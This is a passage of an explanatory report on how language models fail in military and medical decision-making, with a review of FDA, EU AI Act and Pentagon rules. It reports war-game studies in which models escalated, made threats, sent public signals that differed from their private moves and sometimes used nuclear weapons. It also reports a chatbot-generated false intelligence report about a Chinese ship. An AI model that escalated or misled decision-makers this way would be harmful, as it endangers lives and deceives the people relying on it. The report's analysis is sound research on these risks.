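Shrivastava and colleagues also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, this time at a temperature of zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives practically the same answer every time. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than random sampling did. A headquarters that sets the temperature to zero will therefore get steady advice only for one exact wording. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this problem, so anyone who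 measures uncertainty by comparing repeated answers should vary the wording too.

Inconsistent advice isn't necessarily wrong. Two experienced officers might recommend different plans, and several of the 20 plans might be sensible. But an officer who asks once sees one plan and can't tell how different the other 19 would have been.

### Escalation in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, had language models act for several countries in one simulation. The models tended to seek conflict and enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced these models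 several times, so the results are a baseline for later tests rather than a description of current systems.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more often than the others. Models also often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. An agency that used such a model to predict Chinese behaviour might underestimate the risk of an attack, and one that used it to advise the US government might get more forceful options. Unlike a typing error in a patient's message, the country can be a legitimate reason for different advice, so the benchmark alone can't show how much of the difference is bias. The paper describes using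 off-the-shelf models for such decisions as high risk.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more recent models over longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides went through three phases:

1. They assessed the situation and their own abilities.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action and stated a confidence.
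3. They chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Each side chose its move without seeing the other's. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, without numbers that would reveal their order. Occasionally the simulator replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

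No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) says that the chatbots almost always chose to threaten nuclear use, which is a separate move in the game from launching a nuclear attack.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude won every game against another model in scenarios without a deadline, but only a third of its games in scenarios with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline brought defeat closer. A safety test without a deadline would have missed that behaviour.

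The samples are small. Claude won all six games without a deadline and two of the six with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The scenarios also differed in ways other than the deadline. Every game produced a winner, which gives players little reason to back down, whereas real governments can often settle for an outcome that both sides accept.

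Researchers have since studied a wider range of questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading models on decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, as well as escalation.

### Why nobody can calibrate crisis advice

Evaluators can't measure the calibration of crisis advice, because a war game has no right answer to compare with a recommendation. In 1962 President Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba and war did not follow, but nobody knows how often an air strike would have led to war. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a blockade being the best option, evaluators have no record of 100 such crises to check how often the model was right.

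Expert players are a partial substitute for known correct decisions. Lamparth's comparison can show that a model is more aggressive than the people who now advise governments, but not that those people are right, and none of them has managed a nuclear war.

Forecasts are easier to check than recommendations. In Payne's simulation, when a model gives 80% confidence to "the opponent will make a limited strike", the same turn shows whether that happened, so a researcher can measure how well calibrated the forecasts are. But the opponent is another language model, and a model could forecast Gemini's moves with perfect calibration and still be badly wrong about the Chinese general staff.

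War games are more useful when the user decides what counts as a correct answer. A defence ministry can forbid a model to recommend nuclear use, run a scenario 300 times and count violations. If it finds none, the true rate in that scenario is probably below 1%. It can repeat the test after a software update, with new wording and with a deadline. The results apply only to similar scenarios, and a real crisis may include something the designers did not imagine.

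A model can also cause harm without recommending anything. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to understand events. War games usually supply the facts of the crisis in the prompt, so they don't test this risk.

### GenAI.mil and the war with Iran

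GenAI.mil has given US military personnel and civilian defence staff access to commercial language models since December 2025. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, the Defense Department said that more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 aims to give all three million department personnel access to AI models, at every level of classification, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

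These figures amount to about 15 to 75 prompts per user, or at most four a week, so most people probably used the system for occasional tasks. They don't measure accuracy, but even a low error rate would produce many errors at this scale. If one prompt in 10,000 led to a false statement in a document that somebody relied on, 20 million prompts would produce 2,000 such documents.

Press accounts of the 2026 war with Iran describe the US military using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through the Maven Smart System, software that combines surveillance data and helps staff choose and track targets. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the military used the company's tools in its air attack on Iran within hours of President Trump announcing that the government would stop using them. Futurism's *Moral Hazard*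 cites the same newspaper's figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked using intelligence gathered by Claude.

"Intelligence gathered by Claude" could describe different tasks. A model might summarise intercepted messages, rank targets that people had picked, or suggest new ones. A summary needs to be checked against the messages, a ranking needs a test of whether the top items are really more important, and a new target needs independent evidence that the model identified it correctly. The public accounts don't specify which of these tasks Claude did for which targets, so outsiders can't work out how often its errors could have led to a strike.

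The pace of strikes limits how much checking is possible. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. Reviewing each for an hour would take 125 people. Planners had probably reviewed many of the targets before the war began, and the published numbers don't separate these from targets proposed that day.

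Euronews describes a "challenging transition" from Claude to another model and quotes an expert who expects the military to keep using some chatbot in its operations. Staff would have to recalculate thresholds, as with any change of model, and relearn which kinds of answers to double-check.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented military error involving a chatbot became public on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources and the outlets that retold the story give this sequence:

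1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and misidentified the material on board.
3. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
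4. Commanders took the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials then looked more closely at the report. They discovered that a chatbot had produced the finding and that the cargo was not what it claimed.

The operation stopped before anyone boarded, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". The claim that it "almost started a war" is also a source's judgement. A boarding would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but it would not necessarily have led to fighting.

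Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, which chatbot the analyst used, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", but this doesn't identify the one the analyst used. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the detail about the boarding party to two sources, while other retellings attribute the whole account to four. All the sources are anonymous.

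The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to rigorous verification. This statement neither confirms nor denies the incident. The many other articles about the incident add little confirmation because they rely on CNN's reporting.

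The sources also said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what they produce. They said analysts are under pressure to work faster, and younger ones are more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. The Maritime Executive reports that similar errors had happened before. A January study from the Wharton business school, described in Defense One (2026), found that other users of language models also spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on an answer even when they know it is wrong.

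### Where the doubt could have been recorded

At each step before the aircraft took off, someone could have noted how uncertain the claim was. The table compares what could have been noted with what CNN's sources describe.

| Step | What someone could have attached | What the next reader got |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads the intelligence on the manifest | Which item is ambiguous, and how many independent sources identify it | A question to a chatbot |
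| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The other identifications that appear in repeated answers, and how often | One conclusion |
| The chatbot combines open and secret sources | A link from each claim to the message or web page that supports it | One merged account |
| AI formats the report | A likelihood term and a separate statement of confidence, as ICD 203 asks of analysts | A document formatted like any other |
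| The analyst sends the report out | A label showing that a chatbot identified the cargo | A report whose origin officials discovered only later |

CNN's sources don't mention whether the chatbot hedged its answer. If it wrote that the cargo "could be consistent with" a nuclear programme, the second AI step may have dropped the hedge when formatting the text, the error that *Possible or Definite?* measured in clinical summaries. If the chatbot stated the claim as fact, the second step had no hedge to preserve. In either case, the standard format made things worse. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

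Suppose the manifest listed a type of pump that has both civilian and nuclear uses. Asking the same question ten times would have revealed the chatbot's uncertainty if it answered "a centrifuge component" six times and "oilfield equipment" four times, but it would not have revealed an error if the chatbot misread the same abbreviation every time. A person who knew the trade and read the manifest could have caught either error.

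The claim was also so unusual that it needed more evidence than one answer could give. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the ships analysts ask about carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but they would describe a very accurate tool. The chance that a flagged ship really carries such parts is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx 0.9\%$$

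A second source with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance to about 47%. That might justify sending a patrol aircraft to watch the ship, though perhaps not an armed boarding. Passing the first answer through a second AI step adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 0.9% even if that step turns the answer into a formal report.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the war, a US missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, puts the deaths at more than 150. Many critics blamed AI because news had just come out that the military was using Claude. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans.

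The most specific explanation comes from people briefed on preliminary findings, who told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. Air Force Times, which relays this account, adds that officials had not yet explained whether a person verified the target. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note that identified one of its targets as a school. If so, somebody had recorded that the site was a school, but the information never reached the people who approved the strike.

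None of this shows that a generative model invented or misread anything, but it doesn't rule out that one played a part. Claude was reportedly in use during the campaign, and no public account traces what software handled this target's file between the database and the strike. Albergotti's sources may also have had reasons to defend the technology or the people who chose it. An official investigation would need to establish what the target record contained, when somebody last checked it, whether any model summarised or ranked it, and what the person who approved it saw.

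A well-calibrated language model would not have prevented an error of this kind if it had worked from the same record. Given an entry that lists a building as military, the model should conclude that the building is military. The missing signal is the age of the entry. Suppose 1% of listed buildings change their use each year. After ten years without a check, the chance that an entry is out of date is

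$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

A targeting system could calculate this from a date field and refer every old entry to an analyst with recent imagery, without any language model. The 1% is invented, and a real figure would depend on the country and the kind of building.

A rule that a person must verify every target achieves little if too few people know how to do it. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

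### Why shift is harsher in war

Military systems face unintended changes, as hospitals do when their patients change, but they also face opponents who cause shifts deliberately and may know better than the system's owner when it has failed. Suppose an army places ten inflatable and ten wooden decoys alongside its real missile launchers. The attacker strikes nine inflatable decoys, one wooden decoy and ten real launchers. The defender now knows to build inflatable decoys, while the attacker may record 20 launchers destroyed instead of ten.

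Methods that recalibrate from feedback would then make the system less cautious. Under the adaptive rule described earlier, with a 10% target and a step size of 0.02, 20 recorded successes raise the working error rate from 10% to 14%, so the prediction sets get smaller. If the attacker had known the truth, the ten misses would have pushed the working rate below zero, and the system would have returned every possible label until the rate recovered.

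Opponents can also exploit language models because the models read text that anyone can write. The chatbot in the ship incident reportedly combined secret intercepts with open sources. Nobody has suggested that China or Iran planted anything in that case, but misleading a model that reads public posts takes little effort. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 10% chance, and each independent report of troop movements is three times as likely if an attack is coming. Three such reports raise the chance to 75%. If one person wrote all three under different names, they count as one report and should raise the chance to only 25%. A model that treats them as independent will be overconfident, and asking it again won't reveal the mistake.

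Useful data are scarce even without deception. Fudzilla describes an older military algorithm, not a generative model, that was right only about 25% of the time once conditions changed. It cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who attributed such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Carmakers can collect more examples by driving more, but armed forces may have plenty of pictures from drones and satellites and very few from the ground. Similarly, a text model may have been trained on thousands of reports from one war and none from the next, where the place names, units and slang are different.

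There are also too few real cases for testing. A defence ministry can run a simulation 300 times, but no military has 300 comparable real cases of a ship suspected of carrying nuclear parts during a war. Evaluators therefore have to use exercises or older conflicts, which again raises the problem of distribution shift.

Even when it is known whether a model's output was correct, that information is often secret. The ship incident became public about six months after it happened because people talked to reporters. Errors revealed this way are likely to be the dramatic ones, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and the absence of other stories is no evidence that errors are rare. Secrecy can also prevent the company that built a model from ever learning which outputs were false, and an analyst may not have clearance for the later report that proves an assessment wrong.

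An armed force could still measure calibration inside its own classified systems. It would have to store every AI-assisted claim with a likelihood, the model version and the sources used, and later have someone other than the author record whether the claim proved true. A port inspection might show within weeks whether a claim about cargo was true, but the force might never learn whether a claim about an opponent's intentions was.

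## What medical regulators require

Medicine, unlike the armed forces, has independent regulators that can demand evidence about a system before anyone uses it. Most of this power applies only if the law treats the product as a medical device, and many of the chatbots and scribes described earlier fall outside the legal definition.

### Why many chatbots and scribes escape review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2016 Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, including some software that supports clinical decisions, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the exclusion for decision support depends on four conditions. In simplified form:

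1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not make the decision for her.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device rules before and after release, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. The table applies the definition to four kinds of product and gives the likely status of each, which can change with the details of a product.

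| Product | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that drafts the note of a visit | Not a device | It records the visit and is not meant to recommend a diagnosis or treatment |
| Chatbot that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from typed notes | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | It can meet all four conditions |
| Model that drafts reports from X-rays | Device | It analyses images |
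| Chatbot that recommends a treatment to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The last row follows CITI Program, a research training provider, which says the device rules generally cover decision support for patients and caregivers. But whether a product counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A scribe does not become a device by adding a diagnosis the clinician never proposed, as four of seven scribes did in one of Draper's test consultations. A company that offers a general chatbot for information can argue that it never intended the product to diagnose anyone. The FDA also has a policy of not regulating low-risk products for general wellness, which it kept when it revised that guidance in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

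The fourth condition also concerns intention. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes it as requiring that the software be "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review. The quoted wording doesn't require evidence that clinicians carry out the review, and the trials of automation bias described earlier suggest that they often don't.

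Language models may be unable to meet the condition. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for products that are devices, acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network well enough for users to fully understand why it made a recommendation. If a chatbot cites a guideline, the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the advice, but not how the model arrived at it. Whether a large group of products gets any review depends on whether such a citation is enough to meet the condition.

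The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said in a video that the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, though the guidance does not specifically mention AI. On 7 January the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA can reinterpret but not repeal them.

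### What the FDA asks about uncertainty

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance sets out what companies should submit when they apply to sell a device that contains AI, but it is not binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and in July 2026 its web page still listed the document as a draft, "not for implementation". Companies have good reason to follow it anyway, because the FDA decides on their applications.

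The draft deals with several kinds of uncertainty:

- **Uncertainty about accuracy.** Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, and the company should compare the end of that interval with a goal it set in advance. If a device detects 90 of 100 cancers, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%, so it would fail a goal of 85%. With 900 of 1,000, the interval is 88% to 92% and it would pass.
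- **Variation between runs.** A company can test the same patient repeatedly under the same conditions (repeatability) or with different operators and devices (reproducibility), and report how much the output varies. The FDA regards such studies as helpful for quantifying uncertainty, but does not expect them of every device.
- **Calibration.** The application should include "an explanation of any calibration of the model output". For a continuous risk score, the FDA lists the calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk, among the possible methods of evaluation.

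The FDA asks companies to explain any calibration of their models, so a company that never calibrated its model has nothing to explain. The agency also wants information on the uncertainty of outputs, to help its reviewers interpret them. But its list of what a device's labelling should contain includes confidence intervals for overall performance, not a measure of confidence in each output the doctor sees.

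The FDA's suggested metrics suit classifiers better than generative models. They cover yes-or-no results, risk groups and continuous scores, and none fits a paragraph of text. A company could adapt the repeatability study by generating the same report 20 times and comparing the meanings, as semantic entropy does, but the company itself would have to justify that method.

One FDA recommendation would transfer well to systems that abstain. Some devices reject poor-quality images before analysing them, and the FDA warns that the rejected images may be the hard ones, which makes the device look more accurate than it is. It advises companies to report the share rejected and to recalculate performance as if the device had failed on all of them. The earlier system, which withheld 200 of 1,000 answers and got 40 of the remaining 800 wrong, has an error rate of 5% on the answers it gave and 24% if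 the withheld answers are counted as errors.

The FDA has also sought outside advice on generative models. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI in medical devices, and a meeting a year later to generative AI devices for mental health. The committee can recommend what evidence the agency should ask for, but neither the agency nor companies have to follow its advice.

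### Robustness, monitoring and planned changes

For robustness, the FDA asks companies to test "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", to a degree that depends on the risk, and to report results by sex, age, race, clinical site and equipment. The draft gives few numbers, but it suggests, as an example, that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical testing.

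Whether the FDA requires a plan for monitoring a device after release depends on the device's route to market. Many devices go through the 510(k) process, which requires showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for these. For devices that go through its full approval process, the FDA may make a plan a condition of approval. According to the FDA, a good plan includes checks for shifts in the inputs, in how common the disease is and in how people use the device.

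Manufacturers have some binding duties regardless of what happens to the draft. They must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and they must verify or validate changes to a device's design before introducing them. These rules predate language models and apply to infusion pumps as well as chatbots. Manufacturers can report a malfunction only if somebody notices it, which is difficult when the error is a plausible sentence.

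A company that changes its model might normally need a new authorisation. Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a company can describe intended changes in advance, get them authorised together with the device, and then make them without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

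Recalibration would fit naturally into such a plan. A company could commit to rerunning 1,000 labelled cases on every new model version, recomputing the abstention threshold, and releasing the update only if the error rate stays below an agreed level. The plan could also include a check on recent cases, like the alarm at 16 misses in 100 described earlier. But a company that rents its model from another firm can follow the plan only if it learns when the model changes.

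### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest technical duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. Many AI-enabled medical devices are in this group, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the amendments agreed this year kept them there. An AI scribe that is not a medical device does not become high-risk under this rule.

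According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define "appropriate", but it requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, ties the level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

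Paragraph 3 of *Article 15* requires the provider to state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the accompanying instructions. Later paragraphs cover errors and faults in the system's environment, as well as deliberate attacks. These attacks include inputs designed to cause mistakes and poisoned training data, which Alber and colleagues simulated on medical models. The law leaves the choice of test to the provider.

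Article 14 also requires human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the article, these people should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably a weak safeguard, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

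### When the EU duties reach medical devices

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

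Medical devices are in Annex I, so the later date applies to them, as the law firm Freshfields also notes. Emergency patient triage is an exception because Annex III lists it as a high-risk use, and the Omnibus gives no later date for an Annex III system that is also a medical device. A company selling such a system would be wise to plan for December 2027.

The AI Act will apply to devices already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A device counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date, so a company that sells its first unit in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Omnibus does not settle whether a new version of the underlying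 language model, or a new temperature setting, is a significant design change, so it is unclear when the duties begin for a product whose model is replaced every few months.

Manufacturers will follow one assessment procedure, set by the EU's medical-device law, for both that law and the AI Act, and the organisation that checks the device will also check the AI requirements. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Device law requires software to be repeatable and reliable, but these terms are also general, so the Commission could replace one duty that has no defined measure with another. A separate proposal from December 2025, described by Taylor Wessing, would go further and make the device rules the primary framework for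 medical AI.

The AI Act requires providers to have a plan for monitoring a system after release. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tests AI products with their developers in a scheme called AI Airlock. In 2025 it also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The scheme and the commission can shape future requirements but do not impose any on manufacturers.

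In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, which accept and produce several types of data, such as text and images. It recommends that developers design these models for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability, and that governments require independent audits of released models that are used on a large scale, with results broken down by groups such as age and race. The advice is not binding, but the audits would go further than the monitoring the FDA generally expects, because someone other than the manufacturer would do them.

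### The requirements compared

| Body | Text | On uncertainty | On robustness | Binding? | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Draft on AI devices (2025) | Confidence intervals for accuracy; an explanation of any calibration; repeat runs where useful | Tests of foreseeable changes; results by subgroup | No | None for performance |
| FDA | Guidance on change plans (2024) | Nothing specific to calibration; a company can include it | Changes authorised in advance | No, but a company that uses an authorised plan must keep to it | None |
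| FDA | Guidance on decision support (2026) | The clinician can review the basis of the advice | No test for exempt software | The guidance no, the statute yes | None |
| EU | AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and its metrics declared in the instructions | An "appropriate level", kept up over the lifecycle | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | None |
| EU | AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can interpret the output and know its limits | People can override or stop the system | Yes, from the same date | None |
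| WHO | Guidance on large multimodal models (2024) | Necessary accuracy and reliability | Independent audits after release | No | None |

None of these texts requires a company to measure calibration. The FDA's draft comes closest, since it asks for an explanation of any calibration and mentions calibration plots. A company could comply with Article 15 by declaring an accuracy of 90%, even if no one knows whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

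None of these documents expressly requires companies to measure calibration again after a change of model or setting, though some general duties suggest a need to. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to describe any differences between the tested and released versions, and any model parameters that users can change. US rules require them to verify or validate design changes. Article 15 requires consistent performance over the lifecycle, which is hard to show with a single measurement. But if a company did not measure calibration at the start, its consistency checks will not include it.

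### Should the rules name a measure?

There are good reasons for general wording. A single limit on expected calibration error (ECE) would make little sense, because the same model could pass or fail depending on how the tester groups the answers, as with the nine animal pictures. Products also need good calibration at different thresholds, depending on the decisions they inform. Methods for free text are also new. Semantic entropy, which appeared in *Nature* only in 2024, misses errors that a model makes consistently, and a law that had prescribed it then would still require it now.

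A regulator can hardly enforce a duty if nobody has to measure compliance with it. Suppose a hospital suspects that a triage tool has become overconfident since its last update. If the company never recorded the tool's calibration, neither the hospital nor the regulator has a figure to compare with, and the company can defend its declared accuracy, which may not have changed. Two companies can also satisfy Article 15 with different metrics, so a buyer can't compare their products. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of putting the article's terms into practice, with the aim of informing the standards and benchmarks that will have to define them. Those standards are late, which is one reason the duties have also been delayed.

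The two cases can be partly reconciled, because a rule can require a measurement without setting a pass mark. The FDA already does this in its draft, where it asks for a confidence interval with every performance figure but doesn't state how narrow the interval must be. A similar rule could ask for a calibration plot with the number of cases behind it, the error rate and answer rate at the threshold in use, and the model version and settings, all repeated after each change. As with recalibration, repeating the measurements would take little work for questions with fixed answers and much more for free text. Regulators would probably have to accept small samples or less frequent checks for products that write free text, which are also the most likely to escape device review.

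## What defence institutions require, and the dispute over weapons

Most of the rules that govern medical products do not cover military AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Defence institutions write their own requirements and judge whether a system meets them, and a defence ministry generally needs no outside regulator's approval before it uses a model.

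### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person need not approve each strike, since a commander can assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to a comment Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was released. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

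| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, though software may find, rank and suggest targets | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Yes, before development and again before use |

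Three senior officials carry out each review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

That section requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to minimise failures. The directive counts decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, so testers have to consider adversarial shift as well as accidents.

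The directive gives no numbers, so two offices could both claim to comply after very different amounts of testing. One might take "sufficient confidence" to mean 95% confidence that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 hits something the commander did not intend. It would then need about 3,000 independent trials without such an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Another might settle for 30 error-free trials, which would rule out only error rates above about 10% at the same confidence level.

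Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon except the AI. The testable requirements for the AI are supposed to put the department's ethical principles into practice. One of these principles is reliability, which requires testing within "explicit, well-defined uses", and a chatbot that answers any question has no such uses until somebody defines them.

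The directive does not mention calibration. It requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits to stop or ask the operator, which is a form of abstention. But those limits concern matters such as time and place, and the directive does not require a weapon to stop when its identification of a target is uncertain.

The rules on changes are stricter than those for most medical products. Engineers must test later changes to check that critical safety features still work, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's environment that call for more testing. If the weapon originally needed a senior review, a substantial change to the algorithm or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new one.

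These requirements do not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship was therefore probably outside the directive, and software that ranks targets for an officer to approve would at most be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. That would require a new definition but would bring targeting software under the testing rules.

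### An overdue update and smaller testing offices

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* expressed hope that the new version would tighten the definitions, because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people use the competing terms interchangeably.

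The defence secretary must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days. Congress has also asked for yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But it has passed no law on the reliability of the AI models the department uses, so the Pentagon can rewrite most of these requirements itself.

The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for developing realistic testing standards and judging whether weapons have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half. A few months later the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The formal duties have not changed, but fewer independent testers are available to carry them out.

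### Rules for chatbots and the push for speed

In December 2024, the CDAO published a toolkit to help project teams identify risks and choose safeguards for generative models used outside weapons. The toolkit is guidance, and teams have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for a task.

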